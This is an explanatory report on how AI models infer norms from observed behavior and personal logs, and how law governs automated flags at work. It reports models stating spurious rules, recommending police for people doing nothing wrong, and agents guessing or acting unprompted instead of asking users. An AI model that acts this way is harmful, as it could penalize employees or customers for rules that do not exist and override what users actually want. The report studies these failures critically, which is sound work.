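The models made poor use of what they saw others do. Another language model graded their written beliefs, and about 70% of human raters' responses agreed with its grades. Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after others' violations, and hardly at all after others behaved acceptably. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that nobody may move within six squares of someone from another group. Over the next 56 steps it saw 173 such moves, none of which drew a red X. Every violation in NormGym draws one, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute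 the belief. The model revised the belief only after it was penalized itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own experience.

Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Joint success rose from 0% to 13.7% in the best version, but the model still hardly revised its beliefs after watching others.

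### Did the models mistake a habit for the norm?

One worry about agents that learn by observation is that they will see everyone doing something and conclude that it is required. To test this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave everyone else in the scene an extra habit unrelated to the norm. In some tests everyone left by the same door, and in others everyone paused after each step. Nobody received a penalty for doing otherwise.

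The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms, and it never named the habit as the norm. This counts against the simple worry that a model will mistake habits for norms, at least where sanctions are visible. The two norms it did worse on each forbade using a particular door. In one of these cases, the model took people's pauses as signs of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door.

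The test covered one model and only norms it had already mastered. It also involved a habit shared by a whole group, so it doesn't show how a model would interpret one person's routine. The red X also gave the model a clear way to tell the norm from the habit. In an office, weeks might pass before anyone visibly objects to anything, and the agent would have to rely on other people's acceptable behavior, which was the evidence the models used worst.

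The models' final beliefs are more concerning. Li and colleagues split each written belief into separate rules and found that 43% of the rules stated by Claude Opus 5 were spurious, meaning that nothing in the norm or the instructions supported them. For a norm about queueing, the model correctly described the bend in the line but added a required exit route and areas where people must not stand. In NormGym, a spurious rule usually does little harm because the newcomer can take a detour to obey it and still succeed, and has no power to punish anyone. If a company used such a model to monitor employees, the model could flag people for breaking rules that don't exist.

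NormGym is simpler than a real workplace in other ways. Each community has one fixed norm, the other people follow scripts, and sanctions are public, immediate and never mistaken. Real sanctions are often late, private or unfair, so they would probably be harder for an agent to learn from.

### Recording frequency and permission separately

Designers can also have an agent store how common a behavior is separately from whether it is permitted. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, describe a system that keeps a record for each behavior, with one entry for how often people do it and another for whether it is obligatory, optional or impermissible. The system can therefore record cheating as both common and impermissible. It fills in the first entry from sentences such as "People never eat on the bus" and the second from sentences such as "You should not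 eat on the bus", and it can leave either entry empty.

Olson and Forbus's system can also record partial knowledge. They imagine a child who sees someone throw peanut shells on the floor of a restaurant and notices that nobody objects. The child can conclude that this is allowed, but not whether it is optional or obligatory. The system can assign belief to "obligatory or optional" as a pair, without having to divide it between the two. Olson and Forbus taught the system only with explicit sentences, so they did not test it on scenes like this one.

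A mail robot built this way would record that people never use the short corridor and leave the permission entry blank. It could ask someone before using the corridor, and it would have no grounds to report an employee who walked down it.

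## Do language models keep what people do apart from what people should do?

Olson and Forbus gave their system separate entries for what is common and what is permitted. Developers do not do this for language models, so researchers test whether a model keeps the two apart by asking both what is common and what is permitted in the same case, then comparing the answers. The experiment most relevant to monitoring began with people, because many models learn to judge from examples that people have labeled.

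### Labeling facts and judging violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented rules for clothing, school meals, online comments and dogs in an apartment building. A dog was unsuitable for the building if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive. One group answered three factual questions about photos of dogs, such as whether the dog was large, without seeing the policy. The researchers then counted a violation whenever someone answered yes to any question. Another group read the policy, judged directly whether each dog violated it, and gave their reasons. Twenty people in each group labeled each of the 2,000 photos.

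The factual answers implied more violations than people found when they judged directly, although the two procedures should agree because the policy depends only on the three features. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for dogs and meals, and up to about 8 points for clothing and comments. Suppose the factual answers of 12 out of 20 people imply that a dog breaks the policy. With a gap of 15 to 20 points, only 8 or 9 out of 20 people who judge directly, knowing the policy, would say that it does. A building that followed the majority would ban the dog if it used the factual answers but admit it if it used the direct judgments.

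The people answering factual questions might have lacked context, so the researchers told another group that the question was whether the dogs would suit small indoor spaces, but the gap remained. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people making judgments give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a wrong judgment could harm someone, while a wrong description is only inaccurate.

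They then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label. Classifiers trained on factual labels wrongly predicted violations more often. Accuracy fell about as much as if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been noise. These were small classifiers rather than chat models, and the labelers were online workers in the US and Canada.

A landlord might object that the factual labels are better, because a dog's size doesn't depend on whether its owner could lose a home. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which way of judging is correct. Their result matters most to an organization that wants software to make the same decisions as its staff. If an employer trains a monitor on logs that contractors labeled "large transfer" or "long break", and then treats every such label as a violation, the monitor will probably be harsher than the employer's supervisors.

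The "descriptive" labels in this experiment record which features are present, not how common they are. The experiment therefore shows that making a judgment involves more than listing facts, but it does not show that people or models mistake unusual behavior for forbidden behavior.

### Asking models whether to call the police

Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, built on this work by asking chat models a question of fact and a question of judgment. They used 928 videos from Amazon Ring home cameras, each showing one person near a home. Annotators saw a break-in or theft in 39% of them. In the rest, the person was doing something like waiting at the door or talking to a resident. The researchers showed frames from each video to three models and asked "Is there a crime happening?" and, separately, "Should the police be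 called?"

| Model | Said there was a crime | Recommended calling the police | Recommended it when annotators saw no crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 20% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 46% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12.3% | 44% | 43.0% |

GPT-4 refused to answer the police question about 80% of the time, and its figures leave those refusals out.

People had become more lenient when they were judging, but these models recommended calling the police much more often than they stated that a crime was happening. The two answers do not necessarily contradict each other, because a resident may sensibly call the police about a prowler who has not yet done anything. Recommending the police for about 40% of the people who had done nothing wrong is harder to defend. Claude 3 Sonnet's rate was only slightly higher, about 47%, for videos that did show a crime, so its recommendation was almost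 useless for telling whether one had occurred.

All three models were 33 to 48 percentage points more likely to recommend calling the police about activity at night than during the day, with the type of activity and other factors held constant. Visitors are less common at night, so the models may have been treating an unusual hour as a sign of wrongdoing. They could also have been reflecting a real link between darkness and burglary, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in neighborhoods with more white residents, other things being equal, although the prompts did not mention the neighborhood. Together, the measured factors explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in the models' recommendations.

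The three models are now several generations old, so the study's percentages may not hold for current systems. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still uses the study as its example of inconsistent norms.

### The average and the ideal

People asked for a "normal" amount of something tend to give a figure between the average and the ideal, as Bear and Knobe found. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, tested whether language models do something similar. In separate conversations, they asked a model for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, for the ideal number, and simply for the number a person watches. The last question asks for a sample, and if the model were only reporting what people do, its samples should center on the average. The researchers measured the drift as:

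drift = (average − sample) × sign(average − ideal)

The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so a positive result means the sample drifted from the average toward the ideal. If a model gives an average of 4 hours, an ideal of 2 and a sample of 3, the drift is (4 − 3) × 1, or one hour toward the ideal.

GPT-4's samples fell on the ideal side of its own average for 304 of 444 concepts, or 68%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. To control what the model knew, Sivaprasad and colleagues also invented a hobby called "glubbing". They gave the model figures resembling weekly hours of glubbing for 100 people, with an average of 45 hours and a grade beside each figure. GPT-4's samples averaged 46.7 hours when more glubbing earned better grades and 36.5 hours when less glubbing did.

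The prompt did not state what period the hours covered, but the model could still average them correctly. When the researchers asked for the average instead of a sample, it gave about 45 under either grading scheme, even though its samples departed from that figure.

The samples also drifted when the researchers reworded the request, and explicit instructions to avoid the bias did not remove it. A prompt full of grades may lead a model to pick a good example rather than a typical one, but that probably doesn't fully explain the drift.

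In a medical test, GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. In 26 of them, the estimate differed from the model's own average in the direction of its ideal, which was usually a quicker recovery. A hospital that used such estimates to plan its beds could discharge people too early.

The drift appears even in models that have not been trained to behave well. The Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters gave samples on the ideal side of the average for 61% of concepts when trained only to predict text, and for 72% when tuned to follow instructions. Larger models also tended to drift more often. These percentages measure how often a sample moved toward the ideal, not how far, and they rely on the model's own estimate of the average, which may be wrong.

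### Predicting what people do in games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared models with records of real behavior. They took 120 pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version of it, which developers had trained further to give responses that people approve of. The task was to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game lasting several rounds:

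- In bargaining, players took turns proposing how to split a sum that lost value with each round.
- In persuasion, a buyer decided whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale, good product or bad.
- In negotiation, a buyer and seller haggled over a price and could walk away.
- In repeated matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, players chose between two options for ten rounds.

The researchers gave each model the history of a game up to a decision and recorded the probability it assigned to each choice, such as "accept" or "reject". Base models' probabilities correlated better with what people had done in 213 comparisons, and aligned models' probabilities did in 22.

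Aligned models did better when there was no history to react to. They won by about 4 to 1 on single-round games and about 2 to 1 on choices between lotteries, and they also did better in the first round of longer games. In the single-round games, their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy, and people's choices were fairly close to it too. Over several rounds, people retaliate, return favors and remember who misled them. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment shifts models toward predicting the behavior people endorse, which helps only where people behave that way.

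Base models still beat aligned models by 105 to 3 in a version of the test that told models to predict what a human would do. A manager who tells an aligned model to "be realistic" about how staff behave may therefore get little improvement. But the count of wins does not measure how much worse the aligned models were, and the people in these games played briefly against software, whereas staff may work beside the same colleagues for years.

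An aligned model might be bad at judging whether an employee's reaction is unusual. Suppose a manager refuses someone a day off, and a week later that person stops answering messages after six in the evening. Many colleagues would recognize this as a common response, but a model that predicts cooperative behavior could rate it as unusual.

### "Who is likely" and "who should"

A model can also treat a request for a prediction as a request for a fair decision. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* with the Normative-Descriptive Calibration Benchmark, which has 697 scenarios in hiring, housing, education, customer service, content moderation and criminal justice. Each scenario describes two people with identical qualifications or circumstances who differ in characteristics such as race, gender and class. The researchers asked six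 models who was likely to get the better outcome and, separately, who should get it.

They treat equal treatment as the right answer to the "should" question, because nothing relevant separates the two people. For the "likely" question, a model may reasonably predict that the person from the historically favored group will do better, since discrimination is well documented. The score is:

separation = share of equal answers to "should" − share of equal answers to "likely"

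In customer service, Claude Opus 4.6 gave equal answers to all of the "should" questions and 2% of the "likely" ones, for a separation of +0.98. In hiring, GPT-5.5 gave equal answers to 56% of the "should" questions and all of the "likely" ones, for a separation of −0.44.

GPT-5.5's negative score looks alarming, as if the model discriminated only when it had the power to decide. Much of it comes from the wording. In 255 scenarios, mostly in hiring and housing, the "should" prompt ended with "You must select one candidate", so a model could give an equal answer only by disregarding the instruction. The "likely" prompt had no such line. When the researchers removed it, every model's score rose:

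| Model | Average separation | Without the instruction to select one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.52 | +0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.42 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.14 | +0.02 |

Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 gave equal answers to nearly every question of both kinds. It did not recommend discrimination, and it rarely predicted any. This could be sensible caution about two strangers, and Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that their score penalizes such caution. The score also ignores whether a prediction is accurate. In education, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted equal outcomes in 60% of the scenarios. In most of the others, it predicted that the person from the disadvantaged group would do better, which earned the same credit as predicting that they would do worse.

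Small changes of wording also mattered in a simplified version of the prompts, where deleting the word "likely" cut GPT-OSS 120B's separation from +0.51 to +0.06, although the prompt still began "In the real world". When choosing between identical candidates, all six models tended to favor the one listed first. A manager who asks a model which of two employees to investigate could get an answer that depends on the order of their names.

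The benchmark results are somewhat reassuring about newer models in roles similar to monitoring. In content moderation and criminal justice, all six models treated the two people in each pair equally in at least 94% of the "should" questions. But the two cases in each pair were identical, so the test could not show whether a model can tell a person who broke a rule from one who did not. The models in the doorbell study failed to make that distinction.

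### Two opposite errors

A model that infers what people should do from what they usually do treats rare behavior as wrong and common behavior as acceptable. It might report the one employee who works at night and overlook a password that the whole office shares. By contrast, a model that describes people as better than they are underestimates how many share passwords, so an employee caught sharing one looks like an exception.

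Most of the evidence here concerns the idealized description. The doorbell study's results for night-time visits at most weakly suggest that models infer what people should do from how often they do it, and in NormGym a model did not mistake a group's habit for its rule.

An idealized description can do a lot of harm if an employer uses it as a baseline. Suppose staff lunch breaks average 50 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5, and the ideal break is 30 minutes. An employer with no records uses a model to estimate the average and gets 40 minutes, halfway between the true average and the ideal. If the monitoring software flags breaks more than three standard deviations above the baseline, it flags those longer than 55 minutes instead of 65. If break lengths follow a bell curve, it flags about 16% of breaks instead of 0.13%, and nearly all of the flagged breaks are ordinary.

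Steering a model away from one error can cause the other. A model that treats every question as one about fairness will not turn a pattern of discrimination into a recommendation, but it also cannot be used to warn an employer that its hiring process is likely to discriminate. The Claude models' scores suggest that a model can both predict what people do and judge what they should do reasonably well if the prompt makes clear which is wanted.

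None of these studies tested a deployed system that judges a person against that person's own past. There, software can calculate the average from the log, which leaves less room for an idealized estimate. But the model could still treat what is usual as what is right, because when an employee goes from 20 downloads a day to 200, it has to decide whether the change matters. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same log twice, asking once whether the downloads are unusual for this employee and once whether the employee did anything wrong. They could then repeat both questions with the company's written rules attached.

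## What follows when an AI assistant learns from one person's logs?

An AI assistant that books restaurants or pays bills for someone can use their own history as a baseline, which saves them a lot of explaining. The baseline is meant to help the person, not to catch them doing something wrong. But the assistant can still end up treating the history as a rule, because it has to decide what to do when the person asks for something new or asks for nothing.

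### How a habit becomes an instruction

*PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts what people do on their phones by how often it recurs. A "moment" is a one-off, such as looking up a train to a town the user will visit once, and the agent carries out the request as worded. A "preference" is a repeated choice, such as always ordering food through the same app. If the user says only "order lunch", the agent fills in the usual app. A "routine" recurs more often and under similar conditions, such as checking the weather at seven each morning, and the agent makes a suggestion unprompted.

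To find routines, the software groups similar records and gives each group a confidence score:

confidence = steadiness of time and situation + number of records + similarity of the records

If the score passes a threshold, the software stores the group as a routine. The habit then works as an instruction, because the agent can act on the history alone. The score measures how regular the habit is, but not whether the user wants it to continue.

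In PersonalAlign, the agent only makes suggestions, which the user can ignore. The user needs that option because the suggestions are often unwanted. Lyu and colleagues used two months of Android records from 91 people and picked out 100 moments when the user needed no help. Given the user's recent records, GPT-5.1 still made a suggestion at 62 of those moments. Sorting the records into preferences and routines reduced this to 49. Ignoring an unwanted weather forecast takes a second, but an agent that made payments without asking could leave the user unable to pay rent.

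*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that learns when to offer help by watching the user's screen. Coco counts an offer as correct if the user accepts it and as a mistake if they dismiss it. It also looks back for chances it missed, such as times when the user repeated an operation or got stuck, and adjusts to fit these judgments. In a week-long study with ten people, its score for timing offers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.20 to 0.52.

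Counting repeated work as a missed chance to automate is risky because the repetition may be deliberate. An accountant who retypes every invoice to catch errors would seem to need automation. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that repetition shows only where automation might help and doesn't confirm that the person wants it. The accountant can correct Coco by dismissing its next offer.

*HYPERHARNESS* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a user's habits into instructions. A language model reads the user's history and writes a short program for that user. For each request, the program selects past records and gives the answering model instructions for using them. It can give more weight to what the user has stated than to what they tend to do, which is a sensible precaution. But in the tests, the program stays the same for all the user's later requests, so a misread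 habit could affect every answer until someone rebuilds the program.

### What the history leaves out

In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can detect when a user's history is not enough to complete a request. They gave seven agents 130 incomplete requests on a simulated iPhone, along with 3,051 records of an invented user's past activity. One request was "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". Past reservations identify the restaurant, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests. The agents could ask the user questions, which a language model answered.

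Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but it got everything right in only 47.7% of the tasks. It made 76% of the choices correctly when the answer was in the history, and 51% when only the user knew it. The tasks contained an average of 0.89 details that only the user knew, and the agent asked about 0.35 questions per task.

A longer history made agents better at choosing a restaurant but no better at asking about the time. When Ning and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B the full history instead of none, the share of necessary details it asked about fell from 34% to 21%. In its written reasoning, the model often considered asking, then settled on a guess or read too much into past behavior. A long record may make this worse because it nearly always contains a plausible basis for a guess.

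Agents also did worse than usual when a request contradicted a habit, as when someone who normally takes cheap rides asks for a premium one. The history should not matter here, because the user has stated what they want. Agents responded better when the usual option was unavailable, such as when a restaurant was fully booked, and asked 2.3 times as many questions as they normally did. However, only 11 tasks contradicted a habit, and all 130 tasks concerned the same invented person.

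Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to clear up doubts before it started raised its success rate from 39% to 54%, but lowered the share of its questions that were necessary from 60% to 43%. Users may also be unable to answer right away. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Each participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before they could state a preference. Similarly, a user who says yes to a vague question about sharing "account data" may not know what they are agreeing to.

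### Predicting what a person would permit

An assistant that asks permission for every piece of data soon becomes a nuisance. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict users' answers instead. They asked about 200 Americans to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share with which tools. A model then predicted each person's decisions to "always" or "never" share from a baseline that combined their other decisions with those of similar people.

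The model was right 85.1% of the time. A program that always answered yes would have been right 69% of the time, because participants allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions. The model shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold and withheld 14.8% of what they would have shared. Its accuracy dropped to 81.5% for finance in general and 59.1% for details of payment methods, mostly because it refused requests that the person would have granted.

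The two kinds of error have very different costs. A person can reverse a wrong refusal by granting permission, but cannot take back a Social Security number. About 7.2% of the model's approvals were wrong. Suppose a question costs the user one unit of trouble. Sharing automatically is then worthwhile only if a wrong disclosure costs less than:

1 / 0.072 ≈ 14 units

That is hardly true of someone's bank login, though it may be true of their taste in films. When Wu and colleagues counted only the model's most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered only 26% of the requests, so the person would still have to decide the rest.

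Past permissions can also be mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. An assistant that predicted such choices perfectly would repeat their mistakes.

*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ARIEL, a system that applies a user's earlier decision only if it logically implies the new one. If a user agreed to give a bank their full Social Security number to open an account, ARIEL infers that the bank may have part of the number for the same purpose. If no earlier decision settles the matter, ARIEL asks the user.

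### A request to empty the account

Suppose an assistant's logs show someone moving $400 into savings every month for ten years. The assistant then receives a request to send the whole balance, $38,000, to an account that does not appear in the logs. By ARIEL's logic, 120 approvals of $400 do not imply approval of $38,000. They do not imply a refusal either, because the owner has never turned down a large transfer and may be buying a house for the first time.

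The history is still useful evidence. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 comes from a thief, half of thieves' requests would empty the account, and only 1 in 1,000 of the owner's would. The odds of theft are then:

(1 / 9,999) × (0.5 / 0.001) ≈ 1 to 20

The unusual request raises the chance of theft from 0.01% to about 5%. Executing such requests would lose an average of about $1,800 per request, while refusing them would block about 20 owners for every thief. Asking the owner to confirm takes a minute, so it is the best choice here, provided the question goes to the owner's phone or somewhere else the thief does not control.

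Each response can use the past as evidence or as a rule:

| Response | The past as evidence | The past as a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | History helps to identify an account that the request names only loosely | The assistant sends the usual $400 despite the stated amount |
| Ask | The owner's confirmation settles who made the request | No answer is enough, because the transfer is still unusual |
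| Refuse | The unusual request led to an identity check, which the sender failed | The owner has never done this before, and the assistant has no other reason |

An assistant that executes the request without looking at the history gives the past no weight. A refusal may also have nothing to do with habit. If the owner has set a written rule that the assistant must never move more than $5,000 without a phone call, it should hold the transfer until they call, even if they have emptied the account before.

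The real owner may confirm a transfer because a scammer has called and persuaded them that their money is in danger. The assistant could ask what the transfer is for and describe this scam. If the owner says the money is a deposit on a house, ten years of small transfers are no reason to disbelieve them.

An assistant can also make a mistake by repeating what its owner usually does. If the owner loses their job, next month's $400 transfer might leave them short of rent, and an assistant that treats the transfer as routine could send it anyway.

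### Meta's recordings of its staff

Developers also want records of many people at work, to train agents to use computers as office staff do. In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it was installing software called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) on their computers. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the software would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional screenshots. Meta aimed to build agents that could perform work tasks on their own. Employees could help "simply by doing their daily work", according to a memo quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026).

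Meta said its models needed real examples of how people use computers, such as how they choose from dropdown menus. Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that the company said it would not use the data for performance reviews and that the data was "not used for any other purpose". None of the published accounts describes Meta comparing employees with their own past or with each other, so the recording program, MCI, is not a known case of a behavioral baseline.

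Employees could not opt out at first. Many worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their replacements. By early June, more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the program. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. The petition's supporters wanted the program scrapped, and it eventually drew more than 1,800 signatures.

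On June 22, Meta halted the recording because everyone at the company had been able to access sensitive employee data. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations and performance data (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026) described the program as suspended but not permanently canceled. Meta indicated that participation would be optional if it brought the program back.

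Accounts differ on whether Meta trained a model on the recordings. Stan wrote in June that the tool feeds the data into Meta's models, while Business Standard reported in September that Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it trained models on it. It is well established that Meta collected the data for training, but not that it trained any model on it.

### Would an agent copy the habits of watched workers?

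People who know their employer is recording them may work differently than they otherwise would, so an agent trained on those recordings could learn habits of compliance as if they were good practice. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and the accounts of MCI do not show that it happened at Meta. It rests on two better-supported points: some workers change what they do when a record can be used against them, as the machine operators who limited their output did, and an agent that learns by imitation copies behavior without access to the reasons for it.

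Suppose the employee who lost access after downloading 200 files has to move another 200. To avoid being locked out again, they move 20 a day for ten days. The log shows ten days of work with no alerts. An agent trained to imitate it could learn that moving 200 files takes ten days, and work at that pace even in a company without monitoring software. Inferring the employee's goals instead of copying their actions might not help, because the agent could conclude that the employee prefers small batches.

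The argument is weak for the skills Meta said it wanted, because people probably choose from a dropdown menu much the same way whether or not anyone is recording them. It is stronger for decisions about how fast to work, when to ask for help and whether to try a new method. Even there, being watched can improve work, as it did for the remote workers in Kenya.

Developers could try to keep only the recordings of good work, but the result would depend on how they define "good". If they discard every session that set off a security alert, they will remove some thefts, but also remove the approved migration that took one morning and keep the one that took ten days.

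The pauses that Meta allowed could also skew the data. Employees had good reason to stop the recording while they handled passwords or medical papers. An agent trained on the rest would have few examples of people handling confidential material, which is where it would most need to learn care. Recording those moments too would be a poor solution, given what happened to the data. A company could instead give the agent its written rules for confidential material.

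Researchers could test the argument by recording two groups of staff who do the same work and know they are being recorded, but questioning only one group about unusual activity. They would then train a copy of the same model on each group's logs and give both copies a 200-file migration. If only the copy trained on the questioned group's logs spread the job over ten days, the habit would have come from enforcement rather than from the recording itself.

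## What should be required before a departure from habit counts against someone?

Laws on automated decisions mostly regulate how an organization makes a decision, including whether a human takes part and whether the person affected can find out the reasons. They seldom require the organization to show that the person broke a rule. An employer could obey most of these laws and still treat 20 downloads a day as someone's limit, as long as a manager made the decision and explained it.

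### When a flag counts as a decision in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. The regulation's preamble includes monitoring for fraud and tax evasion among the things a law may authorize. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, have a human step in, and challenge the decision.

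The wording leaves open whether a flag is already a decision. The Court of Justice of the EU settled this for credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA scores people by grouping them with others who have comparable characteristics, which is close to a peer baseline. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

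A flag from an outside company could count as a decision for the same reason, if the client nearly always acts on it. When an employer's own software locks an account, the lock is the automated decision, and Article 22 covers it if it affects the employee seriously enough. Losing access for an hour probably isn't serious enough, but losing access or pay for a month probably is. A flag that only prompts an analyst to look at the log falls outside Article 22.

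In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess them automatically, so that they can contest the result. A phone company had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told CK only that it had given certain personal data equal weight, and according to the Austrian court, the information it provided suggested that CK was creditworthy. The EU court said that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

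For the employee with a mean of 20 files, a standard deviation of 4 and a threshold of 3, such an explanation could be that 32 files would not have triggered the lock. The employee could check that against the log, and would also see that the company's only reason for the lock was a comparison with the employee's own past behavior. If an organization says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

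Article 22 may change as part of a wider data protection reform. EU governments agreed their position in October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to agree its own in February, Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. In *The Digital Omnibus*, the campaign group EDRi welcomed an early draft from the governments that dropped the proposed changes to Article 22. Barczentewicz (2026), a critic of strict readings of the GDPR, reports in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that a later draft, from May, rewrote the article but kept the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. The current article applies until both institutions agree on a text.

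### Laws that reach further or less far

| Law | Does it reach a flag? | Does it reach a final decision? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if a decision depends heavily on the flag | Yes, if it is fully automated and significant |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, through duties on the system that raises it | Yes, with a right to an explanation |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Yes, through duties on monitoring systems | Yes, and a human must make the most serious ones |
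| California's rules | No | Only if no human was meaningfully involved |

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses of AI includes monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behavior, and deciding whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim public benefits. Suppliers must test and document these systems, and the organizations that use them must assign people to oversee them. A listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, so a supplier cannot avoid these duties by arguing that its software only prepares a human decision. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these rules to December 2, 2027. Systems in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

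The list has gaps. The entry on credit scoring leaves out systems that detect financial fraud. A model that only selects benefit claims for review, like the British one, is hard to classify because it neither grants nor revokes anything. Some of the simplest baselines may not count as AI, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude certain basic statistical predictions, such as those that just use an average. A z-score on downloads might therefore fall outside the Act, while a more elaborate model with the same effect would be covered.

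The Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, but not warehouse employees or bank customers. It covers both automated monitoring and automated decisions and goes beyond the AI Act, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Platforms must tell workers what they monitor. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write this into national law. Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* describes uncertainty about how they would do this, and couriers' rights may differ between countries for some time.

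In California, businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, must follow new rules from January 1, 2027, according to the state privacy agency's statement *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (CPPA, 2025). According to the National Law Review, people will be able to opt out in some contexts and to learn how a business used the technology in a decision about them. The rules do not apply to government agencies, and the underlying privacy law exempts much of the financial data that banks hold.

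California's rules also do not apply to decisions with human involvement. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, this requires a reviewer who can interpret the software's output, weighs it with other information and has the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer does all this, the decision falls outside the rules even if the reviewer agrees with the software 99 times in 100. In Europe, that rate of agreement might suggest that the employer draws strongly on the score.

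### Do human reviewers correct flags?

Article 22 and California's rules both apply less once a human takes part in the decision, which makes sense only if reviewers catch the software's mistakes. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, and much of it is discouraging.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment for the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany received AI recommendations while making hiring or lending decisions. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. A fraud analyst faces a similar problem because a biased flag looks the same on screen as a sound one, though the experiment did not test fraud detection.

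Benefits staff have followed scores even more closely. From 2014, Polish job centers used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz. The software's accuracy is unlikely to explain so low a rate, because it sorted people using a short interview, and accounts of the system mention staff who lacked time or feared trouble with their supervisors.

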